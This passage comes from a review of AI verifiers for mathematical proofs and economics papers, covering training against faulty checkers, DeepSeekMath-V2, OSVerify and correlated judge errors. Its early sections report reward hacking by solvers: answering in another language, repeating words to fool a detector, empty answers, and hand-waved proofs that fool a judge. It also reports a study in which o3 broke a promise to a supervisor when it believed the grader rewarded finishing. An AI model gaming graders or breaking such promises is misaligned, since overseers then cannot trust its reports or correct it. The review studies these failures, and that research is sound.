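False rejections were much less harmful than false acceptances, which let a solver skip the problem. A solver that learns to avoid false rejections still has to solve it. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo, another small model, learned to get past the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

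With an exact checker on one training step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the solver usually kept the trigger. When it did, every answer contained the trigger, so the faulty checker passed them all and the solver learned only from the steps that used the exact checker.

AI judges have similar weaknesses, and the solver can find them without help. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another study Gupta and Joshi review, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the solver worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If its errors were random, a judge with 81% accuracy would usually be more than accurate enough to avoid harming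 the solver.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Most of these experiments use an answer key somewhere. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a solver without one, on proofs in ordinary language. They first had a model write proofs for 17,503 mathematics contest problems. Experts graded a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).

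They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a grade, with a reward of 1 minus the distance between its grade and the experts'. A verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 therefore got the full reward even if the faults it listed were imaginary. To close this loophole, experts also graded the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the grade. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of its criticisms, as scored by the meta-verifier, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grades. Because the meta-verifier's scores were used both to train the verifier and to measure its improvement, the verifier may partly have learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

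The next step was to train the solver. When Shao and colleagues asked it to grade its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a proof followed by a critique and a grade of that proof, and set the reward at

0.76 × the verifier's grade for the proof + 0.24 × the score for the self-critique.

The self-critique score is calculated by subtracting the distance between the solver's grade and the verifier's from 1, then multiplying the result by the meta-verification score. A solver that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns nothing. If the proof is half right, the solver earns up to 0.62 for grading it honestly and up to 0.50 for calling it perfect. Fixing the faults first earns the most, up to 1. "Honest" here means agreeing with the verifier, so a solver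 that spots a flaw the verifier missed loses reward by reporting it.

As the solver improved, its errors became harder for experts to find, and the team automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest grade, the proof gets that grade. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The team sends the remaining proofs to experts or leaves them out. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

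However, if every analysis misses a fault, the procedure labels the proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it. The twelve checks that passed the faulty Manin draft would have led the procedure to label it correct.

At test time, the finished model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and analysed each proof 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs and wrote eight revisions of each, each based on a different analysis, preferably one that reported faults. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. A full run on one problem comes to about 8,000 proofs and, at 64 analyses each, more than half a million analyses.

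| Competition | Result, graded by experts |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems and part of another, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduates) | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that the verifier was still useful after training, at least on 24 competition problems. Shao and colleagues also report that single attempts by their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 further problems. That comparison is much weaker evidence, because the grader was their own verifier, which had been used to train their model but not the other two.

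### MaxProof and the lowest of several scores

*MaxProof* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a less successful training run with an earlier model, M2, in which a single AI judge graded proofs against a marking scheme. The scores kept rising, so the company compared them with an independent grader's. The share of all proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but at most 0.3 with the independent grader had grown from 2.9% to 8.0%.

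The solver had changed its style. Its proofs grew from about 3,500 characters to 10,000. Headings such as "Step 1" and sections called "Verification" came to appear in 70% to 80% of them, and the share opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. At the difficult point of an argument, the solver would write only that something "can be shown". People reading the proofs caught this easily, but the judge sometimes gave them high scores. Because the style shifted gradually, no single training step would have looked alarming.

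For the next model, M3, MiniMax prioritized a low false-acceptance rate over average accuracy. Simple rules give a score of zero to abnormal outputs, such as excessively long ones. A model then rewrites each remaining proof in a standard format, which removes some stylistic cues. Three verifiers with different configurations score the rewritten proof. They use two underlying models between them, and only some have a marking scheme. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

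If errors were random, taking the lowest score would make the checker slightly worse. Three independent judges with error rates of 5% would all accept a wrong solution only about once in 8,000 times, but at least one of them would reject a correct solution 14% of the time, so 1 − a − r would fall from 0.90 to 0.86. Taking the lowest score helps against errors that the solver can learn to trigger, because the solver then needs a mistake that fools all three configurations at once. A mistake that all the underlying models miss would still get through.

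With this training and a search at test time, M3 scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, matching DeepSeekMath-V2 with a far smaller search. A typical setting starts with 32 proofs, revises four of them in two ways in each of up to ten rounds, and checks every proof four times, for about 450 checks in total. The search stops early only if at least two proofs pass all their checks, because a single perfect score might be a false acceptance. MiniMax gives no figure for M3 comparable to M2's rise from 2.9% to 8.0%, so it is hard to judge how well the new design limits false acceptances.

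### Training against a weaker verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted solutions that people could check. They first trained a solver on school word problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The solver became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. As training went on, contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less reliably.

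The alternative was a game between a large solver and a verifier trained with about a thousandth as much computing power. The solver earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong solutions that convinced it when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included solutions from earlier rounds, which they labeled correct or incorrect using an answer key. OpenAI, where the team worked, reports that a trick that had worked in one round therefore no longer convinced the verifier in the next.

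By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those of the original model, although the solver had become much better at the problems. According to The Decoder, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. But that model solved more problems than the helpful solver, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. They suggested letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee (2026) later proposed a similar training method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

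The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with newly trained sneaky solvers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the solver's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the solver's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the solver did not become more robust in the game, perhaps because a solver of the same size can more easily predict its mistakes.

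In another variant, the solver's only reward was the verifier's score. Training often continued until the solver was right less than 20% of the time, although this generally took longer with later verifiers. Every version of the game needed an answer key to train the verifier, and the problems were easy and came from a single collection. It is an open question whether solutions to research problems would become easier to check in the same way.

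### Whether the solver follows the grader

Training can shift a solver towards answers that a grader scores highly even if the solver has no concept of a grader, as may have happened with M2. A solver could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. These two cases are difficult to tell apart. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a solver of the second kind behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims.

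Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model cares about its grader by changing what the model believed graders and users prefer. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model cares about the grader, each copy should write code in the style it thinks the grader likes. They used training to instil these beliefs because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

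The team applied this to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and (as a control) EU law. This trend was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, behaviour changed little between versions.

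A further test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using the tool. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. Here is how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
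|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Among models that believed the grader rewards honesty, broken promises fell from 24% to 9% over o3's training, but the other column shows the opposite trend. Testing only the first group would therefore have suggested that training had made o3 more honest. Højmark and colleagues considered several explanations, including that later versions absorb documents better, but found that none accounted for the results.

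They also checked the method on models trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, though less reliably for the model trained to please users. The o3 experiments suggest that replacing the verifier may not be enough, because a solver that tries to satisfy graders in general could adapt to the new one. However, the experiments don't involve proofs, and they don't show that such a solver would fool a proof verifier.

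### Measuring the verifier again

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the solver's output at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted score alongside the reward. Few studies do so. Error rates can change even if the solver never trained against the verifier. In *Variation in Verification*, the share of wrong solutions that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the solvers became stronger.

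Retraining a verifier on the tricks that fooled it helps, but new tricks can still fool it. Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judges on the short phrases that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses the researchers had seen. A new search then found phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. Resistance to old attacks is therefore weak evidence that a verifier has a low false-acceptance rate.

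The verifier that supplied the reward is also a poor choice for selecting among the trained solver's candidates, unless fresh expert grades support using it, as they did for DeepSeekMath-V2. Training has made the solver more likely to write whatever that verifier scores highly, and best-of-N then picks the candidate with the highest score. A verifier that wasn't used in training is safer if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

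## Tests of AI verifiers against expert-graded solutions

The most direct way to measure an AI verifier's errors is to compare its grades with experts' grades of the same solutions. The results depend on how hard the problems are, who wrote the solutions and what the experts count as an error, so the same model can look reliable on one test and unreliable on another.

### Competition proofs graded step by step

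In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 80 problems from ten recent mathematics olympiads, most of which have no short answer to match. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem, and 200 solutions remained after the team removed malformed ones. Mathematicians with access to the official solutions then graded all 1,860 steps, which took more than 500 hours. A step failed if it contained a mistake, lacked support or relied on an earlier mistake. A solution counted as correct only if every step passed, and 42 of the 200 met that standard.

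The team tested 29 verifiers in October 2025 and published two averages for each, an ordinary and a harmonic mean of its success rates on correct and wrong solutions. With 42 correct solutions and 158 wrong ones, these averages are enough to work out the counts:

| Judge | Correct solutions rejected (of 42) | Wrong solutions accepted (of 158) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 15 |
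| gpt-oss-120B | 5 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 126 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 132 |

GPT-5 accepted 6% of the wrong solutions, and GPT-4.1 accepted 80%. Acceptance by GPT-4.1 was therefore very weak evidence that a solution was correct. Of the 167 solutions it accepted, 25% were correct, compared with 21% of the whole set. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

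Older tests did not reveal this weakness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score solution steps, scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. ProcessBench has mostly easier problems, with solutions by weaker models. Even GPT-5 was better at judging whether a solution was correct than at finding the first wrong step. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on correct and wrong solutions, was 89.7% on the first task and 70.6% on the second.

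The expert grades contain errors too. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 200 solutions a year later and found that five of the 42 graded correct had a false step or left out a necessary part of the argument, which a human expert confirmed. These five may include some of the six solutions graded correct that GPT-5 rejected.

### How much depends on the model and the prompt

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether checking proofs takes a frontier model, as GPT-5's lead over the smaller models might suggest. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models judged AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems from three collections. In two of the collections, experts had marked the proofs out of 7, and only a full 7 counted as correct.

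Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a modest gap given the difference in size. Nearly all of the gap came from the small models accepting more flawed proofs. Their false-acceptance rates were 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while false-rejection rates differed by an average of only 1.1 points. The small models were also less consistent. When each judge assessed the same proof three times with the same prompt, the share of proofs that got the same verdict every time was up to 25% lower for the small models.

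Naik and colleagues reviewed the flawed proofs that a small model, GPT-OSS-120B, had accepted, and they describe two kinds of error. Sometimes the model repeated the flawed argument word for word and then approved it. At other times it identified a missing justification, made one up, and accepted the proof as if the solver had included it. A model that makes the second error may have enough mathematical ability to grade the proof, but it is grading its own improved version rather than the proof the solver wrote.

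The prompt mattered as much as the model. A prompt that demanded step-by-step checking made most models so strict that they accepted almost no wrong proofs but also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. The effect also appears across papers. In Pandit and colleagues' test, gpt-oss-120B accepted 20% of the wrong solutions, but it accepted 46% with a single verdict when Nie and colleagues ran it on nearly the same labels with their own prompt and settings.

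Naik and colleagues then had Claude Code, a coding agent, search for prompts that would make GPT-OSS-120B find the actual error in each of 140 flawed proofs. One of the resulting prompts turns the model's habit of inventing justifications to good use. It tells the judge to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. The strictest single prompt caught 108 of the errors, and a set of twelve caught nearly all of them. (GPT-5 Mini had described the errors with the help of reference solutions, and the researchers checked its descriptions for only 15 of the 140 proofs.)

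Rejecting a proof whenever any of the twelve prompts rejects it would discard too many correct proofs, because some of the prompts reject up to 37% of them on their own. A second search therefore produced a voting rule that passes a proof if at least 8 of 12 calls accept it. Five of the calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use specialised ones. On one collection, the vote raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the frontier models. Claude Code tuned the vote on GPT-OSS-120B alone, but the other small models improved too. Averaging repeated verdicts had done little in earlier experiments, so the gain probably comes from asking different questions about the same proof.

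### Harder mathematics, and right verdicts for wrong reasons

Olympiad problems use school mathematics, while *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) takes its problems from undergraduate courses, textbooks and doctoral qualifying exams. Its test of verifiers has 888 AI-written proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation.

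The judges also had to explain their verdicts. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each explanation with the experts' notes, and experts agreed with this comparison 96.7% of the time. The table shows five of the eleven judges, together with their scores as solvers on the benchmark's undergraduate problems:

| Judge | Score as a solver | Correct proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
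|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 | 21% | 27% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 4% | 62% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 22% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 6% | 51% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5 | 5% | 61% | 32% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but its explanation matched the experts' in only three quarters of those cases. In the rest, it may have objected to something harmless and reached the right verdict by luck. This is a serious defect if the solver revises the proof in response, because the solver will fix the wrong thing.

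Kong, Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger solvers are generally better at rejecting invalid proofs but may also penalise minor flaws. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b fit this pattern, but Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best solver and accepted more wrong proofs than any other judge. The pattern also depends on the grading standard. Rejecting a proof over a small gap is an error under this benchmark's rules but correct on Hard2Verify, where one unsupported step is enough to fail a solution. Instructions about what counts as a serious error may therefore correct some of the strong models' over-strictness, but they would help less with a judge that never notices the errors.

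Someone deciding whether to trust a pass needs to know how much it raises the odds that the proof is correct. This factor is the share of correct proofs that pass divided by the share of wrong proofs that pass. It was 13.5 for GPT-5 on Hard2Verify, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8 here.

These figures overstate how hard it is to judge an ordinary batch of proofs. Kong, Wu and colleagues kept mainly proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, and discarded those that were easy to judge. This selection helps explain why gpt-oss-120b accepted 61% of wrong proofs in this set and only 20% on Hard2Verify. But best-of-N and training also favour wrong solutions that look right to a verifier, so these figures may be closer to how verifiers perform in systems that use either method.

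None of these tests covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra Pro, the newer models that passed the faulty Manin draft.

### Proofs of false statements

Some wrong proofs arise because the model was asked to prove a false statement. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, a draft on using language models for economic theory, summarises two tests of this failure. In BrokenMath (2025), researchers altered theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. The strongest model wrote a confident "proof" about 29% of the time, and countermeasures lowered the rate but did not eliminate it. In QEDBench (2026), solvers invented algebraic facts to force the requested conclusion, and some AI judges gave these derivations near-perfect scores.

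A judge receives the same false statement as the solver and may treat it as true. It would then be less likely to reject a step that leads to that statement, especially if it tends to fill in missing justifications itself. Asking the judge to look for a counterexample to the statement before it reads the proof would be a sensible precaution.

In a small trial, Koren had Claude Opus 4.8 work on one problem, about grading incentives, in three ways. When a second model was assigned to refute the first, the pair caught three of their own false claims. The document that looked most finished came from a single pass that had no separate check. One problem is too little to generalise from, but the result is a reason not to judge a proof by its polish.

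### Choosing which error to limit

Plain accuracy is a poor way to compare these judges. A program that rejected every Hard2Verify solution would never identify a correct one, yet it would be right 79% of the time, compared with 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The program's balanced accuracy is only 50%, but this measure treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. GPT-5 had a false-acceptance rate of 6.3% and a false-rejection rate of 14.3%. A judge with those two rates swapped would have the same balanced accuracy. If 1% of candidates are correct, however, people relying on that judge would read 16 accepted solutions for each correct one, compared with 8 for people relying on GPT-5.

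Nie and colleagues score a verifier by the share of wrong solutions it can reject while rejecting no more than a set share of correct ones, say 5%. They call this *one-sided verification*. The idea comes from Neyman and Pearson's theory of statistical tests, where the experimenter likewise fixes one error rate and minimises the other.

Capping false rejections makes sense if experts will read whatever passes. A wrong proof that gets through wastes some of their time, but a correct proof that the verifier rejects may be lost for good. If no expert will read the results, the user has reason to cap false acceptances instead. A high one-sided score therefore shows that a verifier is a useful filter, but not that the proofs it passes can be trusted without expert review.

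### How OSVerify works

Changing a judge's cut-off only moves it along the same ROC curve. Rejecting more wrong solutions at the same false-rejection rate requires a better curve. OSVerify is designed to achieve this by separating the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter.

First, a model splits the solution into two consecutive parts, then splits each part in two unless it is too small to divide. This gives up to seven pieces of text, including the whole solution.

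A model then checks each piece for errors. It gets the problem and the entire solution every time, so that it doesn't report a definition as missing when an earlier page contains it. For each suspected error, it quotes the passage and explains why the solution would fail. At this stage false alarms are acceptable, because the aim is to find at least one real error in every wrong solution.

Finally, a model checks each proposed error separately, 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is nonexistent, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The error's score is the share of "serious" verdicts. The solution gets the score of its highest-scoring error, because one serious error is enough to invalidate it. OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches the cut-off.

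The method relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. For example, the Hard2Verify graders had passed a solution to a problem about a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. The solution included the false claim that every cut must then run the full length or width of the large rectangle. The claim sounds plausible and got past several rounds of human review, but a sketch refutes it once somebody questions it. The sketch shows a square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half cut vertically. The vertical cut stops in the middle of the square, and no three of the rectangles share a corner.

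Nie and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on research-level proofs. The area under its ROC curve was 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual proposed errors. These are different tasks, however, and GPT-6 Astra, rather than people, labeled the proposed errors. The second figure also does not cover errors that nobody proposed.

Taking the worst score means that every false alarm is another chance to reject a correct solution. If a correct proof receives five false alarms and the validator has a 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the proof has about a 10% chance of being rejected, which is twice the 5% limit. The validator therefore has to be strict about what it confirms.

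### OSVerify against repeated verdicts

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify in October 2026 on three sets of solutions. The first, Putnam100, has 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The second is Hard2Verify with the five corrected labels. The third, FirstProof-Eval, has 94 solutions to 20 research-level problems.

The team chose two fairly weak models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini, because the latest models might solve many of these problems themselves and then compare answers. That would reveal little about how well a model can check a proof it couldn't produce. The two chosen models also came out before the Hard2Verify and First Proof problems.

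Each method had to reject no more than 5% of the correct solutions. The table shows the share of wrong solutions it rejected within that limit:

| Model and method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, one verdict | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 verdicts | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |
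| gpt-5-mini, one verdict | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| gpt-5-mini, 16 verdicts | 58% | 83% | 43% |
| gpt-5-mini, OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

A single judge scored zero on two of the sets because it rejected more than 5% of the correct solutions. That broke the limit, and a single verdict has no cut-off to adjust, so the judge got the same score as a verifier that accepts everything. For the rows with 16 verdicts, the researchers counted the votes to reject and chose the cut-off that worked best within the limit, rather than using a simple majority.

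Collecting more verdicts on each whole solution did not close the gap. Going from 16 to 64 verdicts changed the gpt-oss-120b result on Putnam100 from 41% to 40% in a separate run, and left it at 36% on FirstProof-Eval. OSVerify also did better when both methods used a similar number of tokens. At about 128,000 tokens per Putnam100 solution, it rejected 86% of the wrong solutions, while repeated verdicts rejected 41%.

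OSVerify's validation step also improved PFBV, a verifier that rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks and checks each one. PFBV rejected 90% of Hard2Verify's wrong solutions with repeated votes and 94% when OSVerify's validator confirmed its objections. The 94% is higher than OSVerify achieved with its own search for errors, so the validation step may be more valuable than the search.

The exact percentages are uncertain, partly because the sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 correct solutions. A 5% limit allows just two false rejections on the first set and one on each of the others, so a single unusual proof can move the cut-off. The researchers also chose the cut-offs using the test solutions, which favours any method with an adjustable score. To check this on Putnam100, they set the cut-off with 100 other correct solutions. At the 5% target, OSVerify then rejected 2 of the 50 correct solutions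 and 45 of the 58 wrong ones. Voting rejected nothing, because even a unanimous vote to reject carried too high a risk of false rejection under the rule that set the cut-off. OSVerify's advantage over voting therefore seems real, at least on these problems.

The gain from training is harder to interpret. Nie and colleagues trained the validator on 1,687 proposed errors, labelled partly using the verdicts of a model with access to reference answers. The validator improved most on Putnam100, where the correct solutions are all official and the wrong ones all came from AI models, so it could have learned to recognise the official style. Training added only 4 points on FirstProof-Eval, where AI models wrote most of the solutions, and nothing on Hard2Verify.

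Even the better results would leave experts with many incorrect solutions to read. If 1% of candidates were correct and the FirstProof-Eval rates held, experts using OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b would read about 45 solutions for each correct one. They would read about 68 with 16 verdicts and 100 with no verifier.

### Errors in economics papers

Outside mathematics, an AI verifier recently came close to perfect on one measure. The economists Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott work on a project that used AI to generate 1,000 economics papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax or a regulation. To find out whether AI could check these papers, they wrote a catalogue of research errors called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they tested how many known errors of the types in the catalogue different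 verifiers would find.

Some eighteen months before the September 2026 report, the first reasoning models found about 30% of errors, a share known as *recall*. By February 2026 the best models found five in six errors, and in July a configuration of OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% recall. The lowest price of 50% recall fell about ninetyfold in a year.

The 99% comes from papers with one known error each. It shows that a model can now find a catalogued type of error in a long empirical paper, which early reasoning models usually failed to do. But Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott report that recall falls when a paper contains several errors. The catalogue may also omit important kinds of error. The test doesn't measure whether a model can judge if the research question was worth asking and the method suited to it, which human referees would also want to know.

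Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, because a verifier that objected to every sentence would find every error. The economists measured *precision*, the share of reported errors that are real, in a separate test based on an expert's judgments. They used an older model, Codex 5.5, because it had the best recall when they selected it. So no single verifier has both figures, and the newer model could have gained some of its recall by objecting more often. The verifiers' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers didn't need human review.

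False alarms matter when people use such a verifier to grade whole papers. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in The Economist that an AI verifier found errors in all 1,000 of the project's papers and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Suppose a verifier reports 20 problems in a paper and each report has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then 64%. A count of papers with at least one severe error can therefore be too high even if most individual reports are right. It can also be too low if the verifier misses errors.

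The Economist also had a company called Refine check 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted in 2026. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person checked the serious findings. One in ten papers had a grave error. This 10% rate is hard to compare with the earlier 84% because the two exercises used different verifiers and different definitions of a serious error, and only the second included a human check.

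The same report describes an experiment on economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University, who found that AI makes a suspected flaw easier to check but can't yet reliably replace the person who suspects it. OSVerify is built on the same division between suspecting flaws and checking them, and Toda's finding suggests that finding errors is the harder part in economic theory too. CRED's 99% suggests the opposite for empirical papers, perhaps because the verifier has a catalogue of what to look for.

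### Where expert grading runs out

The mathematical tests rely on experts to identify wrong solutions, so the experts' time limits how small a false-acceptance rate can be measured. Hard2Verify took about two and a half hours of work per solution. At that pace, grading the 10,000 wrong solutions needed to observe ten false acceptances at a rate of one in a thousand would take 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person. Research proofs would take longer. The tests can establish that a judge accepts 6% or 60% of wrong proofs, but they cannot measure the very low rates needed when correct solutions are rare.

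Benchmark makers can avoid some expert grading by altering theorems to make them false, as in BrokenMath, because any proof of a false statement is wrong. This method can't supply correct proofs, and a judge may find a false theorem easier to detect than a bad proof of a true one. Published proofs can serve as correct examples, but a judge may then guess the label from the style, as might have happened on Putnam100.

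The harder limit on these tests is the experts' own ability. Five mistaken labels among 42 would not spoil a comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, but they would badly distort the measured false-rejection rate of a judge that was nearly always right. As judges improve, the expert will be wrong in more of their disagreements, and someone will have to check each one. Nie and colleagues could do this because the disputed solutions were a page or two of olympiad mathematics with an official answer. If no expert can follow a proof, there is no grade to compare with the judge's verdict, and people can only extrapolate from the judge's record on easier work.

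## Studies of errors that solvers and verifiers share

When no expert can grade a proof, one precaution is to ask several AI judges. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they tend to make different mistakes. In the earlier example, a second check raised precision from 16% to 78% if the two judges' errors were independent, but left it at 16% if they were identical. To measure how much real judges' errors overlap, researchers give them problems with known answers and record a 1 for each error and a 0 for each correct verdict. The *error correlation* ρ between two judges is the correlation between their lists. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same problems.

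### Effective votes

Averaging the verdicts of n judges whose errors are independent divides the variance of a single judge's error by n. If every pair of judges has error correlation ρ, averaging divides it only by

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This quantity is called the *effective number of votes* and comes from survey statistics. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so any number of judges with a correlation of 0.4 is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges.

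*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Gupta and Joshi's figure of about two effective votes comes from this paper. The paper also used SNLI, which is similar to MNLI, AlphaNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a story, and RewardBench, which asks which of two responses is better.

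| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

By the same formula, nine judges are worth exactly two votes when 1 + 8ρ = 4.5, which gives a ρ of about 0.44, the correlation on RewardBench.

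The panel did not clearly beat the best single judge on any of the tests. But finding the best judge takes labelled problems, and someone without any might pick a worse one. On MNLI, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the average judge 67.5%, so the panel was an improvement on choosing a judge at random.

All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the models' errors had been independent. Unanimous labels were still more accurate than majority labels with at least one dissent, which were right only 63.1% of the time. The effective number of votes doesn't directly measure how often all the models are wrong together, because it describes the spread of an average. Two panels with the same average correlation can differ in how often all their members fail together.

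Some of the correlation may come from ambiguity in many of the sentence pairs, since nine models could share a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes even on the 179 MNLI pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and the correlation also appeared on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. Shared difficulty explained 7% to 14% of the shortfall from independent voting on MNLI. That estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, so it probably misses some problems that are hard for models in ways people don't notice.

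The correlation can be higher on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula, the three models together count as 1.2 independent votes.

Reviews of scientific papers fit the same pattern. In a comparison from Carnegie Mellon University, AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than human reviewers' did. Between 82% and 86% of the AI reviewers' points were factually correct, and overlap alone doesn't show error. But three AI reviewers together raised only about half of the specific criticisms that people made, so a fourth would probably have added little.

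### Whether mixing model families helps

In Kohli's panel, judges from different companies shared errors almost as much as judges from the same company, even though developers train their models on different data and with different methods. The two pairs from the same company had error correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three highest correlations were all between companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 votes, less than the full panel of nine was worth, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

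Two same-company pairs are too few to settle the matter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared many more, using 15 open models from five families. Each model judged whether simple claims were true, and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the two false-acceptance rates are a and b, that happens for a share

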